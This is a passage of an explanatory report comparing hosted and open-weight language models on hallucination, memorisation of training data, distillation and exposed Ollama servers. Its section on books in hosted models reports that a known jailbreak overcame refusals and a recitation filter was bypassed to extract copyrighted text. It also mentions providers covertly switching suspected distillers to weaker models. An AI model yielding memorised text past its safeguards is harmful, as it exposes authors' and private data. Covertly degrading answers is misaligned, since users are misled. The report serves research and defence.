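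The ranking here also depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages among those it mentioned, but the lowest rate per prompt of the five models, 2.2%. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

Claude Haiku 4.5's results show that one of these tests can be a poor predictor of another. The model invented the smallest share of packages and guessed relatively little on AA-Omniscience, but it did worst on references. One reason may be that AA-Omniscience encourages models to decline to answer, while a request for a list of references makes them more likely to produce one.

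### Model size

Model size confounds any comparison of hosted and self-run models. Suppose large models give false answers 10% of the time and small ones 30%, whether or not their weights are public. If 90% of hosted requests go to large models and 90% of laptop requests go to small ones, the hosted answers will be false 12% of the time and the laptop answers 28%. Someone comparing only these two figures might attribute the difference to open weights, when it comes entirely from size.

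Larger models usually hallucinate less than smaller ones from the same family. In Naser's audit, the rate fell from 49.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 33.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick, and from 23.3% for GPT-5-nano to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini. But Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer packages than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests for hallucination without requiring factual knowledge. In one part of the test, a model reads descriptions of a small simulated world and answers questions about what it contains or what will happen next. GPT-5.5 did best and was wrong 5.0% of the time. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, two large open-weight models, were wrong 9.3% and 14.3% of the time. The best closed models made fewer errors than either of them, as did two small closed models, o4-mini (7.4%) and o3-mini (8.1%). But GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper closed model, was wrong 21.5%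 of the time, more often than either open model.

Closed models had a clearer advantage on a harder test. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and coding, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside coding, a claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. Without web search, the Claude models' average hallucination rates fell as capability increased, from 79.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. Four open-weight configurations from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had rates between 75.8% and 80.1%, about the same as Haiku. These open-weight models are large enough to need data-centre hardware, so size alone doesn't explain their results. Fan and colleagues suspect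 that the closed models reason more effectively.

The choice is much narrower on a phone or laptop. Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, and its weights would take up roughly 109 gigabytes even if compressed to 4 bits each. Cohere says it needs at least one or two data-centre chips. Much smaller models can still have low hallucination rates. On an older version of the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model can achieve such a rate while answering almost no questions correctly, as long as it declines to answer the ones it would get wrong.

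Naser, Churilov, and Fan and colleagues all accessed the open-weight models through APIs. Their results therefore compare open and closed models on hosted servers. They don't measure hallucination in a model that a clinic has compressed to fit on a laptop.

### Remedies and the access they need

Most remedies for hallucination work from outside the model, so a deployer can add them to an open or a closed one:

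| Remedy | What it needs | Available for a closed model through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Training to abstain | The weights, or the provider's fine-tuning service | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning |
| Instruction to abstain | Control of the prompt | Yes |
| Retrieval with citations | Documents or a search engine | Yes |
| Checking answers against sources | The finished answer and the sources | Yes |
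| Repeating the question | Extra computing | Yes |
| Detector using token probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | Only if the API returns them |
| Detector using internal activity | The model's activations | No, unless the provider runs it |

To train a model to abstain, a developer can start by asking it thousands of questions with known answers, several times each. The developer then pairs each question the model usually gets right with the correct answer, and each one it usually gets wrong with "I don't know". Supervised fine-tuning on these pairs makes the model more likely to decline to answer questions like the ones it got wrong. The pairs have to be based on the model's own answers, because a set made for a large model would train a small one to state many facts it never learned.

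Further training can weaken this habit, just as it can weaken refusals. Fan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar material made models less factual, and other research in which reinforcement learning made them less likely to decline unanswerable questions. The shop that fine-tunes a model on old emails could therefore make it less truthful and less safe.

Models also seem to guess when people most need them to decline to answer. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up and others about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented works but tended to guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because their training data contained just enough about them to prompt a guess. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.2 decline considerably more often but made DeepSeek's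 models decline less often.

### Looking the answer up

Retrieval gives the model text to work from, so it doesn't have to rely on memory. The hospital group could divide its treatment guidelines into short passages and use a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers. When somebody asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and finds the passages whose lists are closest in direction to the question's. It then puts those passages into the prompt and tells the model to answer from them, with a citation for each claim. Web search does much the same with pages from the internet.

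Fan and colleagues measured the effect of web search on two hosted models. The figures are hallucination rates:

| Questions | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
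| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

On average, search halved Opus 4.5's hallucination rate. Search greatly reduced errors about medical guidelines but didn't help GPT-5.2 with legal cases, so a clinic would benefit from it more than a lawyer would.

Search was better at preventing invented sources than at making the models report real ones correctly. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the source didn't support was still 51.6%, down from 73.8%. One cause was that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. The hospital group could avoid this problem by converting its guidelines to plain text.

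Fan and colleagues tested only the closed models with web search, because the GPT and Claude APIs had it built in and the APIs for the open-weight models didn't. Built-in search is an advantage of those hosted services, although API customers could use the same models without it. The deployer of an open-weight model has to connect a search engine and pay for the searches, as the clinic would with gpt-oss. VentureBeat lists built-in citations among the features of Command A+. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with little knowledge may work well with search, since they can recognise when to look something up. But a model that doesn't know what an abbreviation means may search for the wrong thing.

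Popular chatbots still give outdated answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026) reports that the chatbots were usually right. But in mid-September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July, and Gemini and Claude sometimes gave an old rate for payments to asylum seekers. Full Fact has urged the companies to make their chatbots check live, authoritative sources for facts that change.

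### Checking the finished answer

A deployer can also check an answer after the model has written it. Fan and colleagues built such a checker to grade their test. It extracts each factual claim with its citation, then searches for the source, repeating the search up to five times if it finds too little evidence. It then downloads the full text, including PDFs, selects the most relevant passages and uses a model to judge whether they support the claim.

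Reading the full text matters because a citation can look right and still be misleading. In one example, a model's output cited a real paper about a set of test questions to support the claim that the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time. A checker given only the title or a short search-engine extract could easily have accepted the claim.

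On more than 120 claims about research papers, the checker agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the reference was real and 87.9% of the time about whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time about whether the reference supported the claim. Their work took about ten hours.

Suppose the hospital group's model makes 100 claims, of which 30 lack support, and the checker is right 88% of the time about both supported and unsupported claims. It will flag about 26 of the 30 unsupported claims and 8 of the 70 supported ones. Removing the flagged claims leaves about 65, of which 5% or 6% are unsupported, compared with 30% before. The drawbacks are the loss of eight supported claims, extra computing and a slower answer. If the checker uses a public search engine, the group also has to keep patients' details out of the search terms,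 or it will lose some of the privacy it gained by running the model itself.

Programmers can check whether a package suggested by a model exists, but a package that exists may still be unsafe. Churilov found that the models suggested at least 23 package names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries later removed. Within six months, about 1% of the invented names had become real packages, and one of those packages contained malware. A company that lets its programmers install only packages from an approved list would avoid this risk.

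Asking the same question again is a simpler check that needs no sources. Naser found that 28.6% of the references a model gave in only one of three attempts were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Checking whether different models gave the same reference also worked. Of the references that came from a single model, 16.5% were real, compared with 95.6% of those that came from three or more. The models seem to produce the same real papers consistently but different false ones each time.

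This filter discards real references that a model gives only once, and it fails when models share a mistake. All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 package names, so checking whether the models agreed would not have caught them. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of all five models.

### Detectors that read probabilities and activations

Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty while the model is writing. One such sign is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

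entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, because the tokens are equally likely.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, check an answer for hallucination by comparing its token entropies with those from answers that a judge has marked as correct. They calculate the share of these reference values below the new answer's average entropy and the share below its highest entropy. The score is the square root of the product of the two shares. If the average is above 80% of the reference values and the highest is above 95%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95), or 0.87, which suggests a hallucination. The calculation needs only the answer the model has already produced, so it adds almost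 no delay.

The detector's accuracy is modest. Villani and colleagues measure the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Across eight sets of questions, the detector scored between 0.57 and 0.79 on the open-weight Llama 3 8B and between 0.62 and 0.74 on the closed GPT-4o-mini. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same answers to set up the detector and to test it. They also tested only short answers from fairly old models. A hospital could use the score to decide which answers to send to the slower source checker, but the detector misses too many hallucinations to be the only check.

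The detector can't work with a closed model whose provider withholds the token probabilities.

Detectors that read activations require more access to the model. The hospital group could train a probe on its own copy of a model, much as Anthropic does for weapons questions, using past answers that its doctors have marked as true or false. Villani and colleagues cite earlier work that detected false statements from a model's internal states. Their comparison includes EigenScore, a method from that line of work that measures how widely the representations of several answers to one question are spread. It did not perform significantly better than their entropy score. Methods based on uncertainty can also miss false claims that a model learned from its training text, because the model may repeat them with complete confidence.

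## Experiments on leakage of training data

When a model is almost certain of every next word, it may be reciting text from its training data. Researchers say a model has memorised a passage if training encoded it in the model's weights, which gives those exact words an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorised passage. It is evidence of memorisation, but a model can memorise passages that nobody manages to extract.

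### The chance of an exact passage

The usual test splits a passage from the training data in two. Researchers give the model the first part, x, and calculate the chance that it continues with exactly the tokens y₁ to yₙ of the second part:

p = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the training data include a letter with the words "Mrs Hale lives at 12 Mill Lane, Overton". A researcher types "Mrs Hale lives at", and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "12", then 0.8 to "Mill", 0.95 to "Lane" and 0.5 to "Overton" (ignoring the comma). The chance of the full address is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 34%, so it should appear about once in three attempts. A model trained without the letter might give the same words probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.001, and would then produce the address by chance about once in 17 million attempts.

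The chance shrinks with every added token. Researchers commonly supply 50 tokens and test for the next 50, or about 37 words, which Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes as the field's minimum for claiming extraction. For a continuation of that length:

| Probability of each token | Chance of all 50 | Average attempts needed |
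|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 10¹⁵ |
| 0.871 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1.7 |

Most studies count only exact matches, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). They therefore miss a copy that differs only in having "Mom" instead of "Mum".

Tests on short passages overstate memorisation, because a model can complete a common phrase without having memorised any particular document. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), using OLMo 2, an open-weight model whose training data are public. They compared Wikipedia passages from the training data with similar passages that the model could not have seen. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it completed the unseen passages about 24% as often as the training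 ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were just predictable text.

The same kind of comparison set the threshold probability for memorisation of books in Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, at between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Nobody could extract such an unlikely passage by prompting repeatedly, but someone with the weights can calculate its probability and show that the model memorised it.

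### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book in steps of 10 characters, so the passages overlapped heavily, and counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls within at least one extracted continuation. The models were trained to continue text and had not received the later training that produces a chatbot, so refusals did not affect the results.

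Llama 3.1 70B reached about 96% coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Demanding a higher probability shows how readily the text comes out:

| Book | Model | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| *Harry Potter* | Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
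| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 1 65B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Pythia 12B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The developers of all three models trained them on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both of these novels. But models don't necessarily memorise the books they are trained on. Meta's models had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

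Coverage of the same book also differed greatly between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. All three are open-weight, so these differences come from how developers train their models. Meta's newer models generally memorised more than its older ones of the same size.

An average across many books would hide how much a model has memorised of individual ones. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the model had memorised practically all of *1984*. Cooper and colleagues also got it to produce a near-exact copy of the whole of *Harry Potter* from just the opening words. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match.

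To check for false alarms, they ran the test on books published after the models' training. In one, a 2025 novel, every passage had a probability at least a trillion times below their threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Low coverage is weaker evidence, because longer prompts can extract more text. Coverage of *Beloved* by Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompts grew from 50 to 800 tokens.

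These results apply only loosely to the clinic's patients, because a famous novel appears on the internet in many copies and quotations, while a letter may appear once. But rare text can still leak. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites early research that extracted hundreds of exact training passages, some of them rare and sensitive, from a model the researchers could only prompt.

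### Books in four hosted models

Hosted models have refusals and filters that could keep memorised text from reaching users. In August and September 2025, a team that overlapped with the one behind the open-weight tests tried to get books out of four of these models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, scored each attempt by near-verbatim recall:

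recall = words in long matching passages ÷ words in the book

A passage counts only if it contains at least 100 matching words in the book's order, with small gaps allowed. The largest amounts of *Harry Potter* that they recovered in a single run were:

| Hosted model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching passage | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
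| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of three of them, including *1984*. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these scores to rank the models, because they used different settings for each. The scores also aren't comparable with the coverage figures for Llama, which combine many short tests, each with a prompt taken from the book.

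The experiment shows that refusals and filters failed to stop services from four leading companies from releasing memorised text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but a known jailbreak overcame this. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter, but a more intensive attempt recovered text from later chapters, so the refusal had hidden memorised text that was still in the weights. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training can also bring back suppressed text, although Cooper disputes their estimates of how much of each book returns.

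All four models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations, so the scores may not describe current services. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their results in September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the warning. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app, though the researchers don't attribute this to their findings. When they checked again on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems.

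These researchers could check every page they extracted against the real *Harry Potter*, which is easier to buy than to extract. An outsider looking for private information, such as a letter or an address, may have no way to tell whether the model's output is memorised or invented.

### Removing duplicates and personal details

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing repeated text from the data before training. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* summarises earlier findings that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger and when passages appear in it more often. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also lists duplication as a known cause of memorisation, and cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

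A program can easily find identical documents, but near-copies are harder to find. Two websites might publish the same letter with different headings and spelling, and the training data would then contain most of its words twice. Quotations cause a similar problem. Microsoft's open-weight model Phi 4 could reproduce a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, although Microsoft didn't train it on whole copyrighted books. The passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources.

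Some repetition is deliberate, because developers want a model to learn more from their best sources. When training VaultGemma, an open-weight model with a billion parameters, Google sampled most documents fewer than three times but some up to seven times. Google also filtered out certain personal information before training. Such a filter can look for phone numbers and email addresses, but it is more likely to miss a sentence that identifies a patient by an unusual illness and home village.

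Both measures protect every copy of a model, hosted or downloaded, but they give no guarantee about the personal details that remain.

### Training with a privacy guarantee

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the weights. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the weights to predict that example better. VaultGemma's training limits the length of each gradient g to a maximum C, then adds random noise before averaging over a batch of B examples:

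clip(g) = g × min(1, C ÷ |g|)

average gradient = [clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(g_B) + noise] ÷ B

If the clipping limit C is 1 and an unusual letter produces a gradient of length 20, the program shrinks the gradient to length 1, so the letter has no more influence than any other example at the limit. The added noise then hides much of that influence. Dividing by the batch size B also reduces the noise, which is one reason private training needs very large batches. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences each, and Google used 2,048 specialised chips to train it.

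The resulting guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, but it applies separately to each copy of a repeated sequence. If a sequence appears seven times, the combined epsilon could reach 14. Ignoring delta, this would allow the sequence's presence in the training data to make an outcome about 1.2 million times as likely. Deduplication therefore strengthens the privacy guarantee and also directly reduces memorisation.

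Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data, giving it 50 tokens from each as a prompt and checking whether it produced the next 50. It found no memorisation, even when it counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10% as matches. The existing Gemma models it tested for comparison, which had been trained without differential privacy, all showed some memorisation.

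This privacy came with a large loss of ability. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The first three rows come from the *VaultGemma* paper, and the last two from Ramesh and colleagues, who scored the factual accuracy of text the models wrote.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
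|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Factual accuracy, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual accuracy, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Performance on trivia suffered most, which makes sense because a trivia answer may appear in only a few documents. Some of Gemma 3's advantage over VaultGemma probably comes from better training rather than the absence of differential privacy, because Google built VaultGemma with the data and older methods of Gemma 2.

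A hospital that wanted to publish a model trained on patients' letters would have good reason to accept the loss in performance from differential privacy, because no server-side filter can protect the letters after release. Most developers have released open-weight models without this privacy guarantee. When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start, but it is far smaller than the models companies usually deploy.

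### Filters and withheld probabilities

A copied-text filter compares a model's answer with a collection of protected texts and blocks the answer if a long stretch matches. Google runs a recitation filter on Gemini. In the *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* experiments, Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book. Ahmed and colleagues also encountered this filter and bypassed it. Across the four services, they could often send hundreds of requests before encountering a filter, if they encountered one at all.

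Filters that compare a model's output with known texts suit books better than private letters. To recognise a copied letter, the provider would need a collection of letters to compare it with, and that collection would itself need protection from leaks. A strict filter would also block legitimate quotation. For example, a lawyer may want the model to quote a statute exactly, ideally from a legal database. A few changed words can defeat a filter that requires an exact match, but one that accepts looser matches will block more harmless text.

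Providers can make extraction harder to measure by withholding token probabilities. Someone with the weights can calculate the chance that the model will generate a 50-token passage by running it once on that passage. Ahmed and colleagues had no access to these probabilities on the four hosted services, so they had to generate text and examine the output. If a passage has a 0.1% chance of appearing, a customer who tries 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. The owner of a downloaded copy can also control how the model chooses each token, which sometimes produces an unlikely passage in a single attempt.

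Withholding probabilities makes attacks harder, but it doesn't remove anything from the weights, as the *Harry Potter* results show. It also hurts honest customers, who need the same probabilities to compute the entropy score for detecting hallucinations.

### Copying a model's behaviour

A hosted service can also leak its model's behaviour. In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model and trains another on the answers. This resembles supervised fine-tuning, except that a model writes the answers. The second model can learn some of the first model's skills even though the developer never sees the first model's weights or training data.

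Distillation doesn't necessarily take many examples. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a November 2026 review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for powerful chips.

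*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of requests. The three US agencies say the Chinese government probably knew. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory says that by mid-2026 Z.ai had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning.

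The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, but they object that these companies broke the providers' terms of use and took restricted abilities. At talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no specific commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. So the two governments disagree mainly about when distillation becomes theft, and the advisory comes from the US government, whose companies say they are losing out.

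Distillation can move abilities from hosted models to downloadable ones. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who runs a copy gets those abilities without the original provider's classifiers or account checks. A developer who has published a model's weights can't prevent distillation by monitoring requests, because users can generate as many answers as they like on their own machines.

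Providers of hosted models can at least look for unusual patterns of use. A single request may look ordinary, since a billion tokens spread over a million requests is only 1,000 tokens per request. An account that runs day and night, or a new subscription that immediately reaches its limit, is more suspicious. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the advisory recommends that companies detect such patterns better, share more information with each other, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers.

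Those changes can include limiting how deeply the model reasons, or switching the account to a weaker model without saying so. A provider that wrongly suspected the clinic could therefore give the staff less reliable answers, and they wouldn't know that anything had changed.

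## Scans and incidents involving users' data

A provider has to examine its customers' requests to look for distillation, and it usually keeps some of them. Those records can leak, and so can prompts on their way to the model. A clinic that runs a downloaded model keeps its prompts out of the provider's records but has to secure its own computers.

### The path of a prompt

Suppose the clinic employee pastes the patient's letter into a hosted chatbot. The app encrypts the letter before sending it, but the provider normally has to decrypt it so that its classifiers and the model can process it. The provider may then log the letter with the answer. If the employee uploads the letter as a file, the service typically also stores the file so the employee can ask about it later.

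According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, providers commonly store prompts and answers for running the service, training, safety, monitoring abuse and other business purposes. Some keep them for days, others for months or indefinitely. Staff may also read conversations that a classifier has flagged.

Some services openly offer lower prices in exchange for the right to train on customers' data. Others promise zero data retention, meaning that they neither store prompts and answers nor train on them. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, describes a large grey area in between, where providers promise not to train on the data but may keep it for a number of days. Morgan heads Ollama, whose program for running downloaded models competes with many of these services.

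In 2025, how the large providers kept and used people's data depended on the product and the user's settings. Anthropic could keep consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. Once human reviewers had read a Gemini chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. OpenAI normally kept API logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and did not train on API data unless the customer agreed. Companies often revise these terms, so the clinic would have to check the current ones for the exact product it uses.

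If the clinic uses an open-weight model through the OpenRouter marketplace, more companies may handle the letter, because the company that gets the request from OpenRouter may forward it to another. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* points out that each company in the chain can see the whole prompt and answer, but a privacy setting binds only the company that receives the request.

| Stage | Hosted service | Copy on the clinic's laptop |
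|---|---|---|
| Transit | Over the internet, sometimes through several companies | None |
| Review | Provider's classifiers, sometimes its staff | Whatever the clinic sets up |
| Logs and chat history | On the provider's servers, under its terms | On the laptop and in its backups, until someone deletes them |
| Uploaded files | Usually in the provider's storage | On the laptop |
| Use in training | Depends on the contract and settings | Only if the clinic does it |

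A connected search tool can still send the letter off the laptop. Ollama also lists models that run on its own servers, so an employee who picks one sends the letter to Ollama.

### Self-run servers open to the internet

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner can change one setting to let colleagues connect from other machines, but a mistake here can open the model to the whole internet, and Ollama doesn't require a login. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes another way to expose the model by mistake. The standard example for installing Ollama inside a container, a common way of packaging software, also opens it to other machines, and a widely used Linux firewall doesn't block the connection.

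*Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by the security research team SentinelLABS with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, reports finding 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Most of these weren't open all the time. The researchers saw 36% of them only once. A core of about 23,000 servers, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The number open on a typical day was therefore probably much closer to 23,000 than to 175,108. The researchers may also have counted some computers twice, because home internet addresses change.

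A scan like this sends a short request to an address and records the reply. An open Ollama server returns a list of its models and their abilities. The reply doesn't include anyone's conversations, and it doesn't show whether an outsider has ever used the server. Some of the servers may be decoys that security companies set up to study attackers.

More than 48% of the servers advertised tool use. SentinelLABS rates an open server with tools as the most serious risk it found, because a stranger could make it take actions as well as write text. But in Ollama this label describes what a model can do, so it doesn't prove that the owner has connected any tools. Some servers also had a mix of models suggesting that they look up answers in a collection of documents. If such a collection contained patients' letters, a stranger could ask the model to summarise them, but the scan couldn't show which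 collections existed or what was in them.

The security company Intruder searched about 2 million machines with a million exposed AI services for The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026). It could read users' conversations on several chatbots, including one user's full history. It also found more than 90 open installations of agent-building software, in sectors including government and finance, where an outsider could have read the agents' prompts or changed how they worked. Many of these programs don't require a login unless the owner turns it on. Intruder's examples don't show whether anyone had read the content before Intruder did.

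Strangers find new servers quickly. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that Amazon runs tens of thousands of decoys imitating commonly attacked systems, and that the median time before someone first contacted a new one fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Many of the people looking for exposed models don't seem to want the owner's data. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes scanners who asked about 27,000 times how many states the US has, to find out which models would answer. One researcher thought they wanted to use the models for free, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) reports that criminals have since resold such access. Another researcher warned that someone who knew which company owned a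 model could ask it for confidential documents.

### Signs that strangers had been there

Rapid7, another security company, looked for evidence of visitors. On November 10, 2026 it collected the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outsiders' access on 4,209 of them, or 54.8%. Anyone who can reach an open server can add a model to it, and the new model's name then appears in the list. Cornelißen gives these counts:

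| Sign in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Names that look like a visitor's marker | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare network address | 1,817 |
| Models loaded from temporary or throwaway sources | 1,721 |
| Names of well-known closed models, probably given to small ones | 1,190 |
| Names containing the location of a file | 55 |

The counts add up to more than 4,209 because one server can have several signs. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had either not noticed them or not removed them.

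These signs are better evidence than an open connection, because they appear only after somebody gives the server a command, but they don't prove that anyone took data. The 55 file locations show that visitors were after passwords and account settings, but Rapid7 couldn't tell whether they got them. The 54.8% figure could be too high, because an owner may have given a model an odd name, as Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* implies when it describes the names as interpreted evidence. It could also be too low, because a visitor who only chatted with a model would leave nothing in the list, and an intruder could delete an entry afterwards.

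About 28% of the open servers had a model of a kind used to search documents. Rapid7 suspects that many of these servers can access internal company files, but it couldn't confirm this because it didn't send the models any questions.

### A memory leak in Ollama

In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let an outsider copy parts of a server's memory without a password. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) lists prompts, system prompts and keys to other services among the data at risk. The official vulnerability record from GCVE (2026) adds the conversations of other people using the server at the same time, so the flaw mattered most on shared servers. If the hospital group had run an affected version, anyone on its internal network who could reach Ollama might have obtained other employees' prompts, even if the server was closed to the internet. The clinic's laptop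 would have been much safer, as long as nobody had changed Ollama's default setting.

Ollama released a corrected version on February 25, about ten weeks before Cyera publicly disclosed the flaw, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). Owners who hadn't installed it by the time of the disclosure were still vulnerable.

Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were open to the internet. This figure is not a count of victims or of servers running an affected version. Cyera also says Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default, which contradicts both SentinelLABS and the Ollama documentation that Cornelißen cites.

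### Leaks at the large services

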